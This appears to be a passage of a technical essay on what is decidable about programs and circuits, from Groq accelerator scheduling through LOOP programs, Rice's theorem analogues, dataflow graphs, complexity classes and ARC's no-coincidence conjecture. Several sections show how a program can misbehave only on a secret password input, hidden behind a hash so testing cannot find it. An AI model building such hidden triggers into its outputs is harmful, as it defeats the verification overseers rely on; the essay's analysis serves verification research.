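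Because the HC1's weights are built into the chip, a proof about this model without adapters would hold for every working HC1 with the same settings. On other accelerators, the host can load different weights at any time. But fixed weights do not make such a proof easier to find, and the model can still generate answers of different lengths.

### Shared work on the Groq 3 LPX

The newest Groq hardware runs only part of a large model. NVIDIA sells its LPUs in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, which has 256 of them in 32 trays, each with a host processor. The rack works alongside a second rack of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the whole prompt and store intermediate results for each token, adding to this store as the answer grows.

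For each new token, the work then passes back and forth between the two types of chip. The GPUs run attention, the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens. The LPUs run the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, these layers include the experts. NVIDIA's Dynamo software routes each request and coordinates the transfers.

NVIDIA justifies this division by speed and memory. An LPU has only 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, and the stored results for a long text take up a lot of space. The division also suits a fixed schedule, since attention takes more work as the text gets longer, while a feed-forward layer does the same amount of work for every token. NVIDIA does not explain how the LPUs' schedules allow for the router's choice of experts.

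NVIDIA also suggests using LPUs for speculative decoding. A small model on the LPUs quickly proposes several tokens, and the large model on the GPUs checks them all at once and keeps those that match its own predictions. The number of tokens it keeps, and therefore the number of rounds needed for an answer, depends on the text.

In a system like this, each compiled LPU program covers only the work between one transfer and the next. These programs are enough to work out how long each stretch should take. Predicting what the whole system would do also requires the GPU programs, the Dynamo software and the user's request. Even then, the timing could depend on how many other people were using the system.

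### No computer has unlimited memory

No physical computer is Turing-complete, because a finite memory has only a finite number of possible states. One might therefore object that the question is misguided. The TSP's 220 mebibytes are about 1.85 billion bits, so its memory can be in 2 to the power of 1.85 billion states, a number with about 556 million digits. A run without further input that lasted for more steps than there are states would have to return to an earlier state and loop forever, so halting is decidable in principle.

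The argument is correct. Strictly speaking, the halting problem is decidable for any computer with a fixed memory and no external resources. But that includes every laptop, so the argument gives no reason to think that an AI accelerator is more predictable than other computers. People usually define Turing-completeness with unlimited memory so that they can compare what different instruction sets allow.

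This assumption doesn't quite fit the TSP, whose addresses within a memory slice have only 13 bits. Its designers could not add memory indefinitely without changing the instruction format. Ordinary processors have the same problem, though their addresses are much longer. On either kind of hardware, a program can get around the limit by moving data to and from external storage.

Finite memory also doesn't give a useful limit on running time. If a TSP had been running at 900 megahertz since the Big Bang, its cycle count would have 27 digits, while the number of its possible states has 556 million digits. By contrast, the compiled program for ResNet-50 finishes in less than 49 microseconds, or about 44,000 cycles. The compiler can give this figure because the program has no open-ended loops, and could do so however much memory the chip had.

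## Which questions become decidable when loops are restricted?

Halting is also decidable under milder restrictions than a ban on all loops, such as limiting the machine's memory or requiring each loop's number of iterations to be fixed before the loop starts. Which questions about the outputs are decidable depends largely on whether the size of the inputs is limited.

### No loops

Running a straight-line program on every possible fixed-size input decides any semantic property of the program, as long as someone can say which outputs are acceptable. With three input bits and one output bit, eight runs give a complete table of the program's outputs. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, and a semantic property is a list of the acceptable ones. Each extra input bit doubles the number of runs, so the method soon becomes impractical.

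Programs without branches can still treat different inputs differently, and they can compute any function of a fixed number of bits. The TSP chooses between two values *a* and *b* without branching by computing *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*, where *c* is 1 or 0, and *a* and *b* can contain further choices of the same kind. An example is the function that returns 1 if exactly one of two bits *x* and *y* is 1. If *x* is 1, the answer is 1 − *y*, and if *x* is 0, the answer is *y*, so the function is *x*·(1 − *y*) + (1 − *x*)·*y*. Functions of more bits can be built by splitting on the first bit, then splitting each half on the second, and so on, though the resulting program may be very long.

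A straight-line program can also behave differently on a single input than on all others. Suppose the input contains a 64-bit number, and *c* is a product of 64 factors, one for each bit. Each factor is the bit itself where a secret password has a 1, and one minus the bit where the password has a 0. Then *c* is 1 for the password and 0 for every other number. The program *c*·*bad* + (1 − *c*)·*good* performs the same operations every time, but it gives the bad answer only when the number is the password. A tester who tried a billion random numbers would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the password.

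(The formula needs some care on real hardware. In the usual computer arithmetic for fractions, zero times infinity gives "not a number", so an unwanted alternative that overflows would spoil the result. Many processors therefore have a select instruction, which copies one of two values without multiplying.)

A Boolean circuit is a straight-line program on single bits with a fixed number of inputs. Every semantic property of a circuit is decidable, so the only question is how much computation deciding it takes, which is the subject of complexity theory. According to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Borchert and Stephan proposed properties of circuits as a promising counterpart to Rice's theorem in that field.

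### Loops with limited memory

The next case allows loops and branches again but limits the memory. A machine's state is everything that determines its next step: the contents of its memory and registers, and its place in the program. If no new input arrives, each state leads to exactly one next state, so a machine that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same steps forever.

For example, suppose a machine has three bits of memory, which hold a number from 0 to 7. At each step it adds 2, subtracting 8 if the result exceeds 7, and it halts when it reaches 0. Starting from 1, it goes through 3, 5 and 7 and then back to 1. Four steps are enough to prove that it will never halt. If it added 3 instead, it would go through 4, 7, 2 and 5 and halt at 0.

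A machine with *S* possible states must either halt or repeat a state within *S* steps, so a tester can eventually determine whether it halts. The TSP's memory alone has 2 to the power of 1.85 billion states, which is too many to record, but the tester can count steps instead, and the counter needs only about another 220 mebibytes. The tester can also run two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other. If the machine is in a loop, the faster copy eventually catches up with the slower one, and the two are in the same state.

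The program *D*, which does the opposite of what a halting-tester predicts, doesn't refute this tester, because *D* contains the tester and so needs too much memory to be one of the programs it covers. If a tester for all programs that fit into 220 mebibytes could itself run in slightly less than 220 mebibytes, *D* would fit too, and the tester would be wrong about it. A perfect tester for all programs of a given size must therefore need more memory than those programs. No computer can run such a tester for every program that fits on it, though a larger computer can in principle.

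Many machines receive new input while they run, and then a repeated state no longer proves that they will run forever, because the next input may be different. There are infinitely many possible input sequences but only finitely many states, so a checker can find every state the machine can reach. It marks the initial state, then repeatedly marks every state that one input can lead to from a marked state, until it finds nothing new. If the machine gives a forbidden output in none of the marked states, no input sequence of any length can produce that output. To compare two machines, the checker marks the pairs of states they can reach on the same inputs and looks for a pair with different outputs.

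A few contrived properties remain undecidable. Suppose we number all the programs in some Turing-complete language, and ask whether a machine ever accepts an input sequence whose length is the number of a program that halts. For any number, we can build a finite-state machine that accepts only sequences of that length, so a procedure that always answered this question would solve the halting problem. This is undecidable because of how the property is defined, rather than because of anything the machine does.

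### Loops with a fixed count

The third restriction allows numbers of any size but no open-ended loops. Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a small language of this kind. Each register holds a non-negative whole number, and the language has five instructions. X = Y copies the number in Y to X, X = X + 1 adds one to X, and X = 0 sets X to zero. LOOP X and END enclose a block of instructions and repeat it as many times as the number in X.

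The program reads this number once, when the loop starts. If the block changes X, the number of rounds stays the same. The following program therefore doubles X, where it would otherwise run forever:

```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

Subtraction is harder, because no instruction makes a number smaller. Meyer and Ritchie give this program, which subtracts Y from X, or returns zero if Y is the larger number:

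```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

If X is 5 and Y is 2, the inner loop first runs five times and copies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into X in turn, leaving X at 4. The outer loop then runs the inner loop again, which leaves X at 3. A loop can also act as an "if", because a block inside LOOP C runs once if C is 1 and not at all if C is 0.

Every LOOP program halts, because the number of times each loop repeats is fixed when the loop starts. LOOP programs can still multiply, raise numbers to powers, and find the *x*th prime number. Meyer and Ritchie show that they compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that can be built from very simple ones, such as adding one, by substituting functions into each other and by defining each value of a function from the value before it.

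LOOP programs cannot compute every function that an ordinary computer can. Suppose we number all the LOOP programs that have one input, and let *g*(*n*) be one more than the output of program *n* on input *n*. An ordinary computer can calculate *g* for any *n*, since program *n* always halts. But if a LOOP program computed *g*, it would have some number *k*, and its output on input *k* would have to be one more than itself. It follows that no LOOP program can be an interpreter for all LOOP programs. Any language in which every program halts also leaves out some function that an ordinary computer can calculate for every input.

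Meyer and Ritchie proved that a program's length and the depth of its nested loops, both of which can be read from its text, give an upper limit on its running time. For a program of *k* instructions without nested loops, the limit is the largest starting number doubled *k* times. With loops nested two deep, each of the *k* doublings is replaced by raising 2 to the power of the current number.

The subtraction program has seven instructions and a nesting depth of two. With X = 5 and Y = 2, it takes 20 steps by Meyer and Ritchie's count, which ignores LOOP and END. The limit is calculated by starting with 5 and replacing the current number n with 2^n seven times. The first result is 32, the second is about 4.3 billion, and the third has 1.3 billion digits. Meyer and Ritchie admit that limits like these have no practical value.

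A cleverer analysis can do better on some programs, but not on all of them. Meyer and Ritchie proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program with loops nested at least three deep belongs in a faster class than its nesting suggests. They conclude from the same proof that no tool can find every improvement to LOOP programs, if an improvement means fewer instructions or shallower loops without a longer running time. The repeat counts in a LOOP program come from the input or earlier calculations. Groq's compiler avoids the problem because the repeat counts in its programs are constants, so it can add up the exact number of cycles.

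### Always halting but still undecidable

No algorithm can determine, for every LOOP program, whether it returns 0 on every input, although one can check any single input by running the program.

To prove this, take any Turing machine *M*, starting on a blank tape, and define a function *f* as follows:

*f*(*n*) = 1 if *M* halts within *n* steps, and *f*(*n*) = 0 otherwise.

A LOOP program can compute *f* by simulating *M*. It keeps *M*'s state in one register and each half of the tape in another, as a number whose digits are the tape symbols. If there are ten symbols, the program moves along the tape by multiplying one number by ten, dividing the other by ten, and transferring a digit between them. This requires only arithmetic and "if", which the language has. An outer loop repeats the step *n* times. If *M* reaches its stopping state early, the remaining rounds change nothing. The program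 then returns 1 if *M* has stopped and 0 otherwise.

Anyone can write this program mechanically from the description of *M*, without knowing whether *M* halts. If *M* never halts, *f* is 0 for every *n*. If *M* halts after, say, 5,000 steps, *f*(*n*) is 0 up to *n* = 4,999 and 1 from *n* = 5,000 on. So *f* is always zero exactly when *M* never halts, and an algorithm that could decide whether any such *f* is always zero would solve the halting problem.

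*Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses the same idea with the values reversed, so the undecidable question is whether the function returns 0 for some input. Whether two LOOP programs compute the same function is also undecidable, because one of them could be a program that always returns 0.

Some LOOP programs are also hard for people to analyse. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Given *n*, a short LOOP program can try every pair of numbers that add up to 2*n* + 4, and return 0 if both numbers in some pair are prime and 1 otherwise. This program returns 0 for every *n* if and only if the conjecture is true.

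When every run is guaranteed to halt, the hard questions are about all inputs rather than a single run. A run of an arbitrary program may never end. Every run of a LOOP program ends, but no finite number of runs can cover its infinitely many inputs. If *n* were limited to 32 bits, about 4.3 billion runs would settle whether the output is always zero. For *f*, these runs would show only whether *M* halts within the first 4.3 billion steps.

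### What remains of Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem as stated does not hold for LOOP programs. "Returns 0 on input 0" is a semantic property that some LOOP programs have and others lack, and running the program once decides it. Matos therefore calls the theorem false for primitive recursive functions.

Rice, however, originally stated his theorem for the sets of numbers that programs list, and in this form it also holds for LOOP programs. Suppose a tester could recognise some non-trivial property of the set of all numbers a LOOP program ever returns. Because the property is non-trivial, there is a LOOP program *b* whose set differs from the set of all whole numbers in whether it has the property. Given a Turing machine *M*, we can write a LOOP program that returns the same values as *b* until *M* has halted, and after that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its set is the same as that of *b* if *M*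 never halts, and otherwise contains every whole number, so the tester would solve the halting problem. This argument does not apply to "returns 0 on input 0", because that property depends on which input gives which output, and the set alone does not show that.

Some semantic properties of LOOP programs are decidable and others aren't. *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (Hoyrup, 2016) identifies exactly which are decidable, and all of them are combinations of two basic types. The first type requires the function to have particular values on finitely many inputs, such as *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(7) = 12. The second requires every finite part of the function to be compressible to some extent.

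A proof in Hoyrup's earlier note, *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015), makes compressibility concrete. The LOOP programs are again numbered, and the complexity of a list of values is measured by the lowest-numbered program whose outputs begin with that list. This can be computed by trying the programs in order, because every LOOP program halts. In a Turing-complete language, the search could get stuck on a program that never halts.

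Finitely many checks are also enough to decide whether, for every *n*, the first *n* values of the function have a complexity of at most *n*. For program number 1,000, the condition holds from *n* = 1,000 onwards, because the program itself produces the values. A computer can check the cases below 1,000 one by one.

Somebody who could only run the program, without seeing its text or number, could never confirm this property. However many values she had seen, the next one might be so unusual that only a program with a high number could produce it. The text therefore tells her more than testing does, but not much more. Hoyrup shows that, for deciding semantic properties of such programs, having the text is no more useful than being able to run the program and knowing an upper limit on its number.

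Suppose a tester can decide some property from a program's text, and we can run a hidden program whose number is at most 1,000. We apply the tester to every program from 0 to 1,000. Then we run the hidden program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and cross out every candidate that gives a different output. Each candidate that computes a different function will eventually be crossed out. Once the tester's answer is the same for all the remaining candidates, that answer is correct for the hidden program.

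This result concerns what is decidable in principle for a whole class of programs. Reading the code can still save a lot of time and lead to a proof about one program. But a general tool cannot use the code to avoid the problem of infinitely many inputs.

Hoyrup's characterisation covers any class of always-halting programs that a computer can list, including programs guaranteed to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. "Always zero" remains undecidable even when programs are required to be fast. The function *f* above can be made fast by simulating only as many steps of *M* as *n* has digits. It still equals 1 for some *n* if *M* halts, and 0 for every *n* if *M* does not halt.

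### Dataflow graphs

Compilers for AI accelerators usually work on a graph of operations rather than on a program like those of Meyer and Ritchie. In a dataflow graph, each node is an operation, and each arrow between nodes is a queue of data items. A node fires when its incoming queues hold enough items. It removes some of those items, performs its operation, and adds items to its outgoing queues.

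In general, a scheduler has to decide during the run which node fires next. Lee and Messerschmitt (1987) wanted to avoid this overhead on chips that process signals such as sound, and they observed in *Static scheduling of synchronous data flow programs for digital signal processing* that most signal-processing systems do not need run-time scheduling. In their synchronous dataflow model, the numbers of items that a node removes and adds each time it fires are fixed in advance.

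Suppose node *A* adds two items to a queue each time it fires, and node *B* removes three. We want a schedule that can repeat forever without the queue growing, so the queue must be as long at the end of each round as it was at the start. If *A* fires *q*A times per round and *B* fires *q*B times, this means

2·*q*A = 3·*q*B

The smallest positive integer solution is *q*A = 3 and *q*B = 2. In each round, *A* produces six items and *B* consumes all six.

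The order of firing determines how much memory the queue needs. In the order *A*, *A*, *B*, *A*, *B*, the queue contains 2, 4, 1, 3 and then 0 items, so it needs room for four. In the order *A*, *A*, *A*, *B*, *B*, it needs room for six. If the compiled program repeated *A*, *A*, *B*, which does not solve the equation, each round would add one item to the queue, and the queue would grow without limit.

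A larger graph has one such equation for each queue. Sometimes the only solution is for every node to fire zero times. Suppose we add a node *C* that receives one item from each firing of *A* and passes one on to *B*, and *B* needs one of these items each time it fires. Then *A*, *B* and *C* must all fire equally often, but *A* must still fire three times for every two firings of *B*. No repeating schedule can work, and the compiler can report this before the program runs.

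Even when the equations have a solution, the graph may be stuck from the start. If *A* and *B* each need an item from the other before firing, neither can fire. To check for this, the compiler simulates one round, counting the items in each queue without computing their values. If every node can fire as often as the equations require, the queues return to their original lengths and the round can repeat forever. If the simulation gets stuck, no schedule can repeat forever.

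All these checks are quick, and none of them uses the data. They therefore determine how long the queues get and in what order the nodes fire, but not what the nodes compute. If items can be whole numbers of any size, a single node can carry out one step of a Turing machine at each firing, as the TSP could with its host's help, and keep the machine's tape and state in its own queue. Suppose the node also outputs 1 if the machine has stopped and 0 if it has not. The schedule is simple, since the node just fires repeatedly, but whether it will ever output a 1 is undecidable. If each item had a fixed number of bits instead, the graph would have finite memory, and marking its reachable states would answer the question.

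### Switches bring the problem back

Boolean dataflow adds two kinds of node to this model. A switch receives a data item and a control bit, and sends the item down one of two paths depending on the bit. A select takes its next item from one of two paths, also depending on a control bit. Programmers can use these nodes to build "if" statements and loops that repeat until a condition holds.

The number of items on each path now depends on the data, so the equations include the proportion of true control bits as an unknown. In a simple "if", the same bits control the switch and the select. The equations then have a solution whatever this proportion is, because one item leaves for each item that enters, whichever path processes it.

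This no longer holds if the nodes on both paths process items two at a time. Suppose the first control bit is false and the bits after it are true. The first item goes down the false path and waits there for a second. The select must output that item before any other, so the select waits too, and results from the true path accumulate until another false bit arrives. Whether a limited amount of memory is enough depends on the control bits, which the compiler does not have.

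In 1993 Joseph Buck proved that switches and selects, together with nodes that add, subtract and compare whole numbers, are enough to build a universal Turing machine. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every Boolean dataflow graph, whether it will stop or whether it can run in limited memory. The memory result follows because a graph can imitate a Turing machine and, if the machine halts, start another part in which items pile up under any schedule. This graph needs unlimited memory exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide the memory question could also decide the halting problem.

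Compilers can still schedule many graphs with switches. *Scheduling dynamic dataflow graphs with bounded memory using the token flow model* (Buck and Lee, 1993) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a graph to have a bounded cyclic schedule, which returns the graph to its initial state within a limited number of firings. A loop that repeats until a computed condition holds may have no such schedule, even if it needs very little memory, because nothing limits the number of iterations. The usual solution is to choose the firing order during the run. This works without determining in advance whether the program will stop, but it leaves the hardware or software with decisions that Groq's designers wanted to leave to the compiler.

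The router in a mixture-of-experts model is a switch in this sense, and running every expert on every token makes the graph synchronous again. More generally, a compiler can replace a matching switch and select with *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*. Both paths then process every item, so the number of items no longer depends on the data, and the equations contain only known numbers.

This replacement doesn't work for an open-ended loop, because the compiler cannot write out an unlimited number of rounds. It can write out a maximum number that someone chooses in advance, and use the same formula to keep the result unchanged once the condition holds. In the earlier example of halving and tripling, one can check that the maximum is large enough for starting numbers up to 255 by trying them all. For arbitrary loops over numbers of any size, no algorithm can always tell whether a sufficient maximum exists.

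## How much work do the decidable questions take?

Trying every input settles any question about the outputs of a straight-line program, but each extra input bit doubles the number of inputs to try. Complexity theorists study whether other methods can avoid this doubling. They measure how the time or memory a method needs grows with the length of the question, which here includes the text of the program. If the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, the method takes polynomial time, and theorists usually call the question tractable.

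### Four classes of questions

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One of them is whether a given Boolean circuit outputs 1 on a given input. Computing each gate once is enough, so answering the question takes no more work than running the circuit.

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Circuit satisfiability, the question of whether a circuit outputs 1 on some input, is in NP because an input that gives 1 is such a proof. Finding that input may be far harder than checking it. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. The question of whether two circuits agree on every input is in coNP because a single input on which they differ proves that the answer is "no".

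Circuit satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into it. To translate a question, the computer writes the program that checks its proofs as a circuit, with the proof as the input. Some input makes this circuit output 1 exactly when the question has a valid proof. A fast method for circuit satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP. Circuit equivalence is coNP-complete for much the same reason, since a circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no input makes it output 1.

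PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is whether a finite machine with a short description can reach a given state. Suppose a circuit of a few hundred gates computes the machine's next state from its current 100-bit state and a new input. The machine has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so no computer could list them all and mark the reachable ones.

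A slower method needs very little memory. To find out whether the machine can get from state *A* to state *B* within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the method tries every halfway state *M* and checks whether the machine can get from *A* to *M* and from *M* to *B* within half as many steps each. Each check splits in the same way until only single steps remain. The method stores only about a hundred halfway states at a time, but it would run for longer than any computer could last. The question is PSPACE-complete, because any computation in limited memory is itself a machine of this kind.

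Everything in P is also in NP and coNP, and everything in those is in PSPACE. Most researchers believe these classes are all different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) point out in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that someone who can only run a circuit with *n* input bits needs about 2ⁿ runs to find out whether it ever outputs 1. No comparable lower limit is known for someone who also has the circuit's description.

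*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) describes a popular conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that satisfiability for circuits with *n* input bits takes at least 2^(α*n*) steps for some α greater than zero. Even if true, the conjecture would not show that a particular circuit is hard to analyse. If α were 0.1, the bound for 256 input bits would be only about 50 million steps.

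### A program with 256 input bits

A 256-bit input holds only 32 one-byte numbers, a tenth of a single vector on the TSP, but it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. A billion computers that each tried a billion values a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

Many programs can be analyzed without trying every input. If the program adds up the 32 numbers, a person can work out in her head which sums are possible. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make such questions very hard to answer. A hash function turns a message into a fixed-length value that serves as its fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint of a message is quick, but finding a message with a given fingerprint is not.

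SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that produces a 256-bit output. It pads a 32-byte message to 64 bytes and mixes it in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and bitwise logic. The operations and their order are the same for every message of this length, so SHA-256 can be written as a straight-line program. As a Boolean circuit, it has a little over 100,000 gates.

Whether any 32-byte message has a SHA-256 hash of all zeros is decidable, but nobody knows the answer. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the expected number of such messages is about one, and the chance that there are none is about 37%. Anyone could check a proposed message almost instantly. If no such message exists, nobody knows a way to prove it that is much faster than trying every input. The question would be no easier if a compiler scheduled every operation of SHA-256 to the clock cycle.

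A hash function can also hide the password in a program that misbehaves on only one input. In the earlier example, the formula for *c* contained the password, so a careful reader could find it. Suppose *c* is instead 1 when the fingerprint of the input equals a stored fingerprint. The reader can then see that the program checks for a secret input, but has no practical way to find that input or even to tell whether one exists.

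### Predicting a long run

A short program with loops may run for a very long time, and then it would be useful to predict the result without waiting.

Bounded halting is the question of whether a program stops on a given input within *t* steps. Running the program for *t* steps answers it, but a *t* of 1,000,000,000,000 has only 13 digits, so a very short question can take a trillion steps to answer this way.

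No shortcut works for every program. Suppose a tool *F* could always correctly answer whether a program *p* outputs 1 on an input *x* within *t* steps, and never needed more than *t*/2 steps itself. Now write a program *E* that does the following with an input *p*:

1. Run *F* to find out whether *p* outputs 1 within a trillion steps when its input is *p* itself.
2. If the answer is "yes", output 0.
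3. If the answer is "no", output 1.

*E* takes at most half a trillion steps to run *F* and a few more for the rest, so it finishes well within a trillion. When *E* runs on its own text, it outputs 0 if *F* returns "yes" and 1 if *F* returns "no". *F* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

This argument adds a time limit to the one against halting-testers. Hartmanis and Stearns used the same idea in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs given more time can answer questions that no program can answer in substantially less. For example, some questions can be answered in about *n*³ steps for inputs of length *n*, but not in *n*² steps. It also follows that bounded halting has no polynomial-time algorithm when the limit *t* is written in digits, which is proven, unlike the belief that P differs from NP.

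The theorem allows shortcuts for particular programs. For example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* takes *n* rounds, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the sum directly. The programs for which *F* must fail may be unusual ones like *E*, which run the predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

These limits matter when a machine has to predict itself or an equally fast machine. It can always find out what it will do by doing it, but not in advance. If the other machine can run the same predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, no predictor can be both faster than that machine and always right. A machine can fail to predict itself even without a time limit. If it must answer "yes" or "no" to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", either answer will be wrong.

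A much faster computer can predict *E* by running it, because *E* contains only the slower predictor. A computer of equal speed can predict programs that do not use its predictions, or prove a weaker result than the exact output, such as an upper limit on a motor's speed. The theorem only rules out a general method that gives exact answers for all programs much sooner than the programs themselves do.

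### The search for a Rice's theorem for circuits

All semantic properties of circuits are decidable, so a version of Rice's theorem for circuits would have to be that every non-trivial one is intractable. This simple version is false, as it is for LOOP programs, because one run decides the non-trivial property "outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0".

Borchert and Stephan avoided such cases by looking only at counting properties, which depend solely on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. Examples are whether no inputs do, whether exactly seven do, and whether an even number do. They proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard to decide as any question in UP, the part of NP in which every "yes" has exactly one valid proof.

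The proof uses the fact that, for any non-trivial counting property, there is a number *k* such that the property holds for exactly one of *k* and *k* + 1. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on at most one input, and we want to know whether such an input exists. We add input bits and gates so that exactly *k* more inputs give 1. The new circuit then outputs 1 on *k* + 1 inputs if the original circuit had such an input and on *k* inputs otherwise, so we can find out by testing the property.

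Most circuits can output 1 on many inputs, but Valiant and Vazirani had found a way to reduce the number of these inputs. They add random conditions, each of which excludes about half of them, and this leaves exactly one often enough to be useful. Borchert and Stephan therefore concluded that every non-trivial counting property is hard for NP or coNP, provided the translation may use random numbers.

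In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended the result that uses no random numbers to questions in which a "yes" can have up to some constant number of proofs, such as five. They also count pairs, triples and larger groups of proofs, with weights chosen so that the total has the property for one answer and lacks it for the other.

They also considered SPP, a harder class in which the question is whether a count equals a known number or exceeds it by one. "An even number of inputs" is hard for SPP, as is every property for which a fast algorithm can produce arbitrarily large counts that have the property and arbitrarily large counts that lack it. Properties that hold for only finitely many counts, or fail for only finitely many, are probably not hard for SPP. If one of them were, a fast program with access to a solver for NP could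 solve every problem in SPP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues dealt with the simple counterexample in another way. They noticed that deciding "outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0" requires running the circuit but not reading it. They conjectured that if a fast algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's description, then another fast algorithm can decide it by running the circuit on inputs of its choice, knowing only the circuit's size. Both algorithms may use random numbers and make occasional errors. Researchers now call this conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis.

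Barak and colleagues refuted a stronger version, in which the algorithm only has to be right about a chosen set of circuits. Their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers hope that SHA-256 is one of these one-way functions.

The refutation uses circuits whose text reveals a secret that running them does not. Suppose two programs contain the same secret password and secret reply. The first returns the reply when given the password, and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program returns the reply when given the password. Anyone who has the text of both can give the first program to the second and get a 1. Someone who can only run them would have to guess the password, and without it would only see the first program return 0. A single circuit containing both programs would be too big to be its own input, so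 Barak and colleagues added an encryption scheme, which requires one-way functions.

Their original conjecture is "still a major open problem", according to *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021). A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because circuit satisfiability is known to be hard for any algorithm that can only run the circuit.

The Black-Box Hypothesis might also be hard to disprove. A property is sensitive if, for some simple function, changing any one of an enormous number of outputs changes whether the property holds. "Never outputs 1" is sensitive because a function that always returns 0 loses the property if one output changes. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that a counterexample in which a fast algorithm decides a sensitive property from the text would give much smaller circuits for solving circuit satisfiability than researchers expect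 to exist. They conjecture that the hypothesis fails only if circuit satisfiability is fairly easy.

Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for some very weak algorithms. One type is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. These algorithms cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose one of them could recognise a non-trivial semantic property of circuits, which some circuit *C*₁ has and another circuit *C*₂ lacks. For any string *y*, we can write a circuit that counts the ones in *y* and then behaves like *C*₁ if the count is odd and like *C*₂ if it is even. Checking this circuit for the property would reveal whether *y* has an odd number of ones, so no such algorithm can recognise the property.

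This theorem is close in spirit to Rice's proof and relies on no unproven assumptions. But it applies even to the property "outputs 0 when all the input bits are 0", so the algorithms it covers are too weak to run the circuits they are meant to analyse. Practical tools are much stronger, and it is unknown whether a Rice-like theorem limits them.

### Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice

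NP-completeness means that probably no method is fast on every circuit. Engineers only need a method that is fast on the circuits they build, and they often have one.

A SAT solver searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Modern solvers tentatively set one variable and work out which other values this forces. When they reach a contradiction, they find the choices responsible, add a rule that excludes that combination, and go back to an earlier choice. A single rule can exclude a huge number of cases. These solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more.

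In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used SAT solvers to prove that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide them. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. For the numbers from 1 to 7,824, such a division exists.

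Chip designers routinely check that two circuits are equivalent, for instance after software has rearranged a design to save space. The old and new versions usually compute many of the same intermediate values, so a tool can match these one by one from the inputs to the outputs, and each step is easy. Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that Intel had used formal verification instead of conventional testing for the part of its Core i7 processor that executes instructions. The verification took about twenty person-years.

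A problem whose structure makes it easy for people can still be hard for SAT solvers. For example, eleven pigeons clearly can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes, but standard SAT solvers do not count, so the length of the proof they need grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. It is also very hard for them to prove that two multipliers of very different design are equivalent, and they have been useful only against shortened versions of SHA-256.

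Success in chip design is therefore weak evidence of how difficult another kind of program will be to analyse. An engineer who designs an adder knows why it works, and a verification tool can use the same reasons. Training sets a neural network's weights automatically, without anyone having to know why they work. Whether a proof about such a network is feasible may depend on whether its behaviour has reasons short enough to write down and check.

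### Do surprising circuits always have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has turned this into a mathematical conjecture, which Neyman presented in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of the expected 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

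The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are built entirely from reversible gates, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits has the surprising property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have about one chance in a thousand of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The probability of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have this property, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ten ones.

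According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking program *V* that receives a circuit and a piece of advice, which is a text of at most polynomial length, and for which two things are true:

- For every circuit with property *P*, there is some advice that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes *V* accept.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that explains why the circuit has the property, so *V* doesn't have to find that structure, just as an NP verifier doesn't have to find the proof.

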